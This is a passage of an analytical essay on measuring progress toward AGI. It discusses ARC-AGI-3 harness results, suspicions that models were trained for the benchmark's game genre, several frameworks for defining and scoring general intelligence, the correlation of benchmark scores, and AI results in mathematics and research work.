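The adapter also reduced the cost of the runs, from about $26,000 for the best standard run to about $19,000 for the best adapter run. ARC Prize found that, on the cases Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and took less than a third of the time.

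TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. If the no-effort setting leaves no private reasoning to preserve, most of the adapter's gain at that setting must have come from how it keeps and summarises the game's history. TNW concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning. That is true of the comparison between the harnesses, but the same model played in both, and neither harness contained a strategy for any game.

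The adapter supplies memory. People who play these games remember what they were thinking two moves ago, and ARC Prize never asked its human testers to start each turn from a written note. The adapter score is therefore the better guide to whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game. The adapter also passes the test for harnesses suggested earlier, since keeping track of a long conversation helps with almost any task. The standard score measures how well a model decides what to write down, which also matters. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions too, which is reasonable for an agent whose tasks are too long for it to remember in full.

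Only scores from the same harness can show how fast models improved. TNW notes that many reports, including its own first one, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives the 99.9%. In the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.37% in March to 81.2% in November. Even these scores are not perfectly comparable, because around the beginning of June ARC Prize reworded its standard instructions to invite models more explicitly to carry notes forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

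The low spring scores also understated what models could already do. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the hidden games with the standard harness but averaged 41.2% on the public games with the Duke team's harness. The public games are easier, and the Duke team had worked with some of them, but that is unlikely to account for a nearly hundredfold difference.

### Signs of better reasoning

Memory helps a model only if the model learns something worth remembering. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra emphasises the model's notes, which recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand that Astra made up for each game. In a game called s5i5, one note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving two mechanisms that Astra named after their colours. In another game, a single line recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player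 was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise and compact.

Astra also built tools when ARC Prize ran it in Fox and colleagues' harness, which let it write and run programs. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the rules of combat when it encountered combat and another to predict patrols. It wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. GPT-5.5 did not check its predictions when it mistook an unfamiliar game for Breakout.

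With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Instead, it found that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people.

The rise does not quite show that Astra learns faster than people do. ARC Prize paid its human testers for each game they finished, not for saving moves. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a person a second, while thinking hard is tiring, so it makes sense for people to explore by acting. The score penalizes models for extra moves but not for extra thinking, although nobody told the models how ARC Prize would score them. The adapter run at high effort cost about $340 per game, compared with the roughly $13 ARC Prize paid people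 per attempted game. The extra computing matters under Wang's definition of intelligence but not under Chollet's.

### Did companies train for this kind of game?

A company could have trained its model on generated imitations of the ARC-AGI-3 games, as it could with the older puzzles. The games all use the same screen and the same few controls, start with an easy level that shows how things work, and are based on simple ideas about objects, shapes and movement. A model could learn from thousands of imitations to test every control first and to look for a matching shape or a door, much as DeepMind's agents learned to experiment in XLand. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but an outside tester cannot easily tell what a company trained its model on.

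Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% was the first to draw suspicion. Opus 4.8, an earlier model in the same line, had scored 1.5%, and Anthropic's Fable models had scored around 20%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the result to stronger logical reasoning, which let Opus 5 explore and plan with less help. Opus 5 turned tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. But unlike Anthropic's earlier models, Opus 5 was developed after ARC-AGI-3 and its format had become public, and Anthropic had not explained the gain.

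Guanghan Ning runs a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games called Witness, which no company could have trained for directly. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common puzzle mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre, although Witness scores cannot establish what data Anthropic used.

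The model stated the rules before its first move, when it had seen nothing happen. This is good evidence of prior knowledge but not of cheating, because people who know about keys and doors do the same thing. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, also objected that the conventional game may not test novelty at all and that a weak result on a single unusual game may be chance. Opus 4.8 had beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing it badly overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

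Some of that difference may come from how ARC Prize calculates scores. A model that cuts its moves from four times the human number to twice the human number raises its level score from 6.25% to 25%. The same improvement would look much smaller on a test that only counted solved levels. Unless Witness penalizes extra moves as heavily, a modest general gain could produce a large jump on ARC-AGI-3 and a small one on Witness. The two results could therefore reflect broad improvement, some training for the genre, or both, and both seems most likely. Ning expects companies to train hardest on ARC-AGI-3 first and then, as researchers add stranger cases, to produce models that handle abstract puzzles more broadly, which is how coding models developed.

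GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both learned most of the rules of AlienCode, a programming language nothing like an ARC game, so at least part of the summer's progress was general. The evidence from later models is less clear. GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from late September, scored 96.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, scored only 61.9% on AdaExploreBench, whose hidden rules have nothing to do with games, and it had trouble even when those rules stayed fixed. These are different models, but so large a gap is hard to explain if a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 meant that a model could find hidden rules of any kind.

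### The open competition

A leak of the semi-private games could also explain the rise, but the results of the 2026 competition, which ARC Prize announced on 4 December, make a leak less important. Competitors ran their systems offline on the other 55 hidden games, which ARC Prize guards closely and shares with very few partners. Faisal reports that the research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. According to the runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the runner-up finished 1.4 points behind Tufa Labs, and the third-placed NVIDIA team was a further 11.9 points back.

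These entries had to run offline, so they could not use the leading commercial models. They were also the kind of specially prepared system that the official leaderboard excludes, and it is hard to say how much of their success came from that preparation. In a halfway report, ARC Prize described Tufa Labs' entry as a small open model that played by writing and running short Python programs. Tufa Labs found that its handmade tools for the games hurt performance, and that the gains came from better underlying models and from letting the model see the board as a picture. The Duke harness takes a similar approach, and so did Astra when it built its tools for tu93.

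An earlier contest shows how far a system could get with much less understanding. In August 2025, the winning program scored 12.58% on three hidden preview games by learning which actions tended to change the screen and trying those. ARC Prize concluded that it and the runner-up had been searching, hoping to stumble on a winning combination. The later scoring method penalises wasted moves heavily, partly to guard against such programs.

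On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, four teams passed the competition's 85% threshold for the first time. Yi-Chia Chen, competing with the Austrian Fields Model Initiative, came first with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. The ARC-AGI-3 prize remains open. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves $700,000 for the first system to score 100% offline with published code. Nobody has yet matched the best commercial models with the adapter using open software on limited hardware.

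### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it released its data on human players in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI," and offered the data as evidence. Five months later, Astra was more efficient than the median successful human player on nearly every level. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call Astra an AGI, noting that it had said from the start that a perfect score would not be proof.

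In March, before any system had solved ARC-AGI-3, Chollet argued that a true AGI would solve it because ordinary people can. This implies that a system that fails the games is not an AGI, but not that a system that solves them is one, so it is not moving the goalposts to say that a perfect score doesn't establish AGI. ARC Prize also gives a reason why solving the games is not enough. They always respond in the same way to the same action, and each has a fixed ending that somebody designed, whereas most problems outside a game have neither property. The paper calls the gap between AI and people a moving target that needs new tests as AI improves. A series of tests built on that principle can be used to find things that AI cannot do, but no score on it could establish that there are none left.

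According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will focus on what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. They accept that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, citing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They think such proofs draw on the same abilities as the games, namely finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

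Many people would already call that proof an invention, so the new test will have to distinguish a new idea from a very thorough search among old ones. It will also need a different scoring method. An ARC-AGI-3 game can detect a win as soon as it happens because its designer defined winning in advance.

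## Could success in enough known environments amount to general intelligence?

Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks, but most people who use AI want help with familiar things, such as a contract, a spreadsheet or a bug. A system that did nearly all such work well would be useful even if it were very bad at unfamiliar games, and many people would call it generally intelligent. On this view, a system trained in enough known environments would face few tasks that it had not been trained on in some form.

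### Defining AGI by what a system can do

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) set out a detailed version of this view in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. The group included Shane Legg, one of the two inventors of the universal intelligence formula. They argue that AGI should be defined by what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They write that whether a machine thinks is an interesting question, but that what it can do is easier to measure and tells us more about its effects.

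Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on performance, compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and on generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance level. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beats everyone. Deep Blue rates as Exceptional but narrow. The ChatGPT of 2023 rates as an "Emerging AGI", since on most tasks it was only as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent AGI" would match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and they think this level best fits most earlier definitions of AGI.

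An evaluator can show that a system falls short of a level of general intelligence just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Nobody can prove that a system has reached a level, because nobody can list every task. Morris and colleagues instead propose a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. They argue that if a system passes the great majority of these tasks, any undiscovered failures will be too specialised or odd to matter in practice.

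This is a reasonable standard, but AGI requires more than mastering a long list of tasks. Morris and colleagues also require the ability to learn new skills, because developers cannot prepare a system for every use in advance. Suppose a system has mastered 95% of the steps that come up in office work and cannot learn the other 5%. If a job has 20 steps and the unfamiliar ones turn up at random, the system can finish only 36% of jobs (0.95^20). With 99% coverage it can finish 82%, and with 99.9% it can finish 98%. A system can therefore handle most short questions and still fail at many long projects.

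The division into "narrow" and "general" is also coarse. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raised this objection in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how much those tasks differ.

### Ten abilities and one score

"Most cognitive tasks" leaves open which tasks to count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To decide what to test, it divides cognition into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

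| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the table is a better guide to the method than to current AI. The row closest to adaptation is on-the-spot reasoning, which covers new problems that habits and learned procedures cannot solve. In one of its tests, the system must infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. On-the-spot reasoning carries only a tenth of the weight, so a system could score 90 without being able to solve anything new.

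Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that a system with 90 points that couldn't store long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores as well as the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part. If that comparison is right, adding up the points is the wrong way to combine them, and taking the lowest score instead would give GPT-5 zero.

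The total also depends on the weights, as it does for universal intelligence. GPT-5 earned 29 of 30 points (97%) on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 11 of 40 (28%) on speed and the three kinds of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Morris and colleagues about whether it matters how a system succeeds. They warn of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread an entire codebase each time it works on it. They say this workaround takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who cares only about results could answer that a workaround that works is as good as the real ability. If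 this one does break down on long tasks, tests that last for weeks would expose it without anyone having to look inside the model.

Evaluators do not yet have the broad, constantly renewed benchmark that this approach needs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework that builds on the DeepMind levels, finds that existing efforts do not cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

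### Do good scores go together?

An evaluator would not need to test everything if scores on some tasks predicted scores on the rest. Among people they do, to a fair degree. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single factor, g, to explain this. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) examines whether the same holds for AI, and whether the methods with the best scores are also the most general. The highest-scoring methods need not be the most general, because a system can raise its average by specialising in one group of tasks without improving on any others.

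It is tempting to measure a system's generality by how little its scores vary from task to task. But a system that fails everything is as consistent as one that succeeds at everything. With pass-or-fail tasks, the variance is also no help in the cases between:

variance = p × (1 − p), where p is the share of tasks passed

Suppose one system passes all of a suite's 50 coding tasks and none of its 50 legal tasks, while another passes half of each. Both have a pass rate of p = 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, although only the first is a specialist. The variance adds no information because, for pass/fail scores, it depends only on the pass rate.

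Hernández-Orallo looks at a population of systems and averages the correlation between every pair of tasks. A correlation near 1 means the systems that do well on one task also do well on the other, and a correlation of 0 means performance on the two tasks is unrelated. The average depends on both the tasks and the population, so it is not a property of any single system.

Even a perfect correlation does not establish a shared ability. A company might buy more coding data and more legal data for each new model. If its three models score 20, 50 and 80 on coding and 30, 60 and 90 on law, the correlation is exactly 1, but the scores may have risen together only because the company bought more of both kinds of data.

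Language models' scores on different benchmarks are very strongly correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzed 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. A weighted sum of each model's five scores accounted for 90% of the variation in those scores. The comparable figure was 66% in a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, and it is usually 40% to 60% for people.

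Krakauer advises caution because later models are better at almost everything, which by itself produces correlations between tasks. Krakauer also notes that models learn from overlapping text and that companies optimise them for benchmarks they know about. Ilić and Gignac concluded that their result reflected achievement more than intelligence and resembled Cattell's crystallised ability, with little sign of fluid ability.

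The pattern also seems to have weakened. On four benchmarks, a single number per model accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation developing beneath the general factor. But the later group contains only four models, whose scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so a single number would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

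Models near the top of a benchmark also have little room to differ in score, which can by itself lower the benchmark's correlations with others. Researchers had the same dispute about human test scores. Spearman found an average correlation of 0.78 between tests in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a group of normal ability, and critics replied that abler groups often vary less on the tests.

Hernández-Orallo tested whether scores on different tasks are also less correlated among abler AI systems, using entries from a 2015 video-game competition and tiny programs in simple artificial worlds. The scores were not less correlated, but the data did not clearly show that they were more correlated either. This left open whether the best-scoring methods are the most general, and these systems were far simpler than today's language models.

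Given the correlations, a model with high scores on several standard benchmarks will probably do well on another similar one. The correlations are a weaker guide to performance on unfamiliar tasks. For instance, Inkling 2 Small solved most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

### Are the tested tasks a fair sample?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think that evaluators should stop asking about intelligence and measure generality instead, defined as a model's average performance over the whole range of tasks people might give it. They argue that a hidden trait called intelligence adds nothing to that average.

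One paper charts several models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 beside their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and their scores on three practical benchmarks, including one for answering questions and one for picking out entities in text. A model that does better on ARC does not always do better on the others. The paper concludes that the correlation is limited but gives no coefficient, so readers cannot tell whether it is weak or merely imperfect. Even closely related tests normally rank a few models differently, and people's votes also reflect the style of an answer. The charts are a reason not to predict usefulness from one puzzle benchmark, but they don't show how well a broad suite would predict it.

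Dhar and colleagues also argue mathematically for breadth. They claim that testing on n tasks instead of one reduces the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n, which is right in a simple case. If a model's accuracy typically varies by 20 points from task to task, and an evaluator draws 25 tasks at random, the average will typically be off by 20 ÷ √25 = 4 points.

The proof wrongly treats extra questions as equivalent to extra tasks. In its final formula, the error shrinks as the total number of questions grows, but the previous step includes a term that depends only on the number of tasks. In the example, a million questions on each of the 25 tasks would still leave an error of 4 points, because the evaluator would know those tasks perfectly but would have learned nothing more about the others.

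The argument also assumes that the evaluator draws the tasks independently from everything people might ask for. Designers actually pick tasks that are easy to collect and grade, so the tasks in a suite tend to resemble one another. If a model's results on any two of them have a correlation of r, the error becomes:

error = 20 × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

When task scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 25 independent tasks has a standard error of 4 points. If the scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the error is 14.4 points, and adding thousands more tasks with the same correlation would never bring it below 14.1. A large suite of similar tasks can therefore be about as informative as two independent tasks.

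Dhar and colleagues' second measure has a different flaw, because it can rate a more capable model as less general. It arranges tasks by difficulty and defines generality as 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes along that scale. Suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves everything up to difficulty 10. The second model can do everything the first can and much more, but its successes are more spread out, so its generality score is about 32 times lower.

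### Sampling from the games people play

*AI GameStore*, the benchmark of simplified popular games on which early-2026 models did so badly, tries to sample from a range of tasks that people created. Ying and colleagues argue that people design games as small versions of real activities, so the full set of games people could make and enjoy exercises nearly every human ability. By this argument, a system that could learn any of these games as well as a person with the same play time would have human-like general intelligence.

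For their first 100 games, they took the top 100 in five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, 7,500 listings in all, and added 500 independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged which of these a player could play within minutes, which could run as simple browser programs with a score, and which needed no specialist knowledge. Each simplified version took about half an hour to make, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing the program. Participants rated the similarity of the copies' mechanics to the originals at 86 out of 100, against 17 for unrelated games.

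With the same two minutes of play as people, GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 8.3% of the median human score (a chart in the paper puts the best result at 8.5%). Qwen3-VL-32B scored lowest, at 4.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick fell in between. Chance could explain the differences among the top six. The models needed 12 to 18 times as long as people in real time. They did about as badly on games that need little timing, so slow reactions were not the main problem.

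Equal play time controls experience during the test well, but it cannot control experience from before it. Many adults have played similar phone games for years, and the models had read a great deal about games.

The sample is also much narrower than the set it stands for. Because the games had to be short, simple and easy to score, it excludes long stories, negotiations and games that take weeks to learn. Three annotators rated how much the games demand each ability, from 0 to 5. The averages were 2.2 for visual processing and 2.0 for timing, but only 0.5 for discovering hidden rules, 0.5 for reasoning about other people, and 0.2 for memory. A future model could therefore match people on nearly all of the 100 games while remaining weak at discovering rules and remembering. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only a region of casual digital games, and plan to add longer and more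 complex ones.

Newer models have probably narrowed the gap. Epoch AI has models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. In its early experiments, their scores stayed well below an expert's and hardly improved with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched the best humans. These results come from one game, and a higher average does not show that the models now learn from practice.

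### Mathematics, where every rule is known

Formal mathematics is about as well known as an environment can be. In a proof checker such as Lean, the state is what remains to be proved and the actions are the permitted steps of logic. The goal is explicit, nothing is hidden, and the program verifies each step before accepting a proof. Developers can also generate as many practice problems as they like and grade the attempts automatically. If success in known environments were only recall, one would expect to see that in formal mathematics.

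In 2026 AI systems proved theorems there that no human had managed to prove. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that Lean can check. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving problems for which no efficient method is known. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

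OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is even harder to attribute to memory. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω operations when n is very large, and mathematicians had spent decades lowering the best known value of ω from 3 to about 2.37. Many expected the true value to be 2, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have given that answer. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes the AI-generated proof that ω is exactly 2.25.

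As with the Rubik's cube, knowing the rules of logic is only a small part of finding a proof. If a proof has 100 steps and each step offers ten plausible moves, there are 10^100 possible sequences, far too many to try. The system has to judge which approaches are promising, and for a famous open problem nobody can teach it the one that works. In Chollet's terms, the rules are part of the prior knowledge, but much of the solution is still new, so a known environment can still contain new problems.

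These proofs do not show general intelligence either. They could in principle come from a very powerful narrow skill, as Deep Blue's chess did, and Alpöge's contribution to the Riemann proof makes it harder to say how much the model did itself. Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well, because a checker can reward every correct proof. But unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, Claude is a general model that also repairs software and plays unfamiliar games. We need to explain why such models are so much better at some kinds of work than at others.

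In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. They object to treating this as a benchmark, because solved problems are only a proxy for the goal of mathematics, which is understanding.

### Uneven results at work

OpenAI's agents do much worse at some everyday research work than you might expect from its mathematical results. *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how OpenAI uses AI, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

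The averages hide large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

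If enough training leaves little unfamiliar to language models, their failures on serving code are hard to explain, because programming is one of the activities they have practised most. The failures probably occur because this work depends on the details of one company's systems, which an agent has to discover for itself, but OpenAI's figures do not establish the cause. The figures also include no success rate for people on the same tasks. Serving code may simply be harder, and an engineer new to the company might fail at much of it too.

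The rise since March is also hard to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If they learn what agents are good at and make 80% of the tasks monitoring, the rate rises to 68%, even though the agents have not improved.

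In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call a model "jagged" when it performs like an expert on many difficult tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. They want developers to measure and describe this unevenness, which also appears in how OpenAI's systems produce new ideas. OpenAI's AI found a new construction for the Unique Games Conjecture, but Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea behind that work. Two months later, researchers who worked on the same stage of GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.
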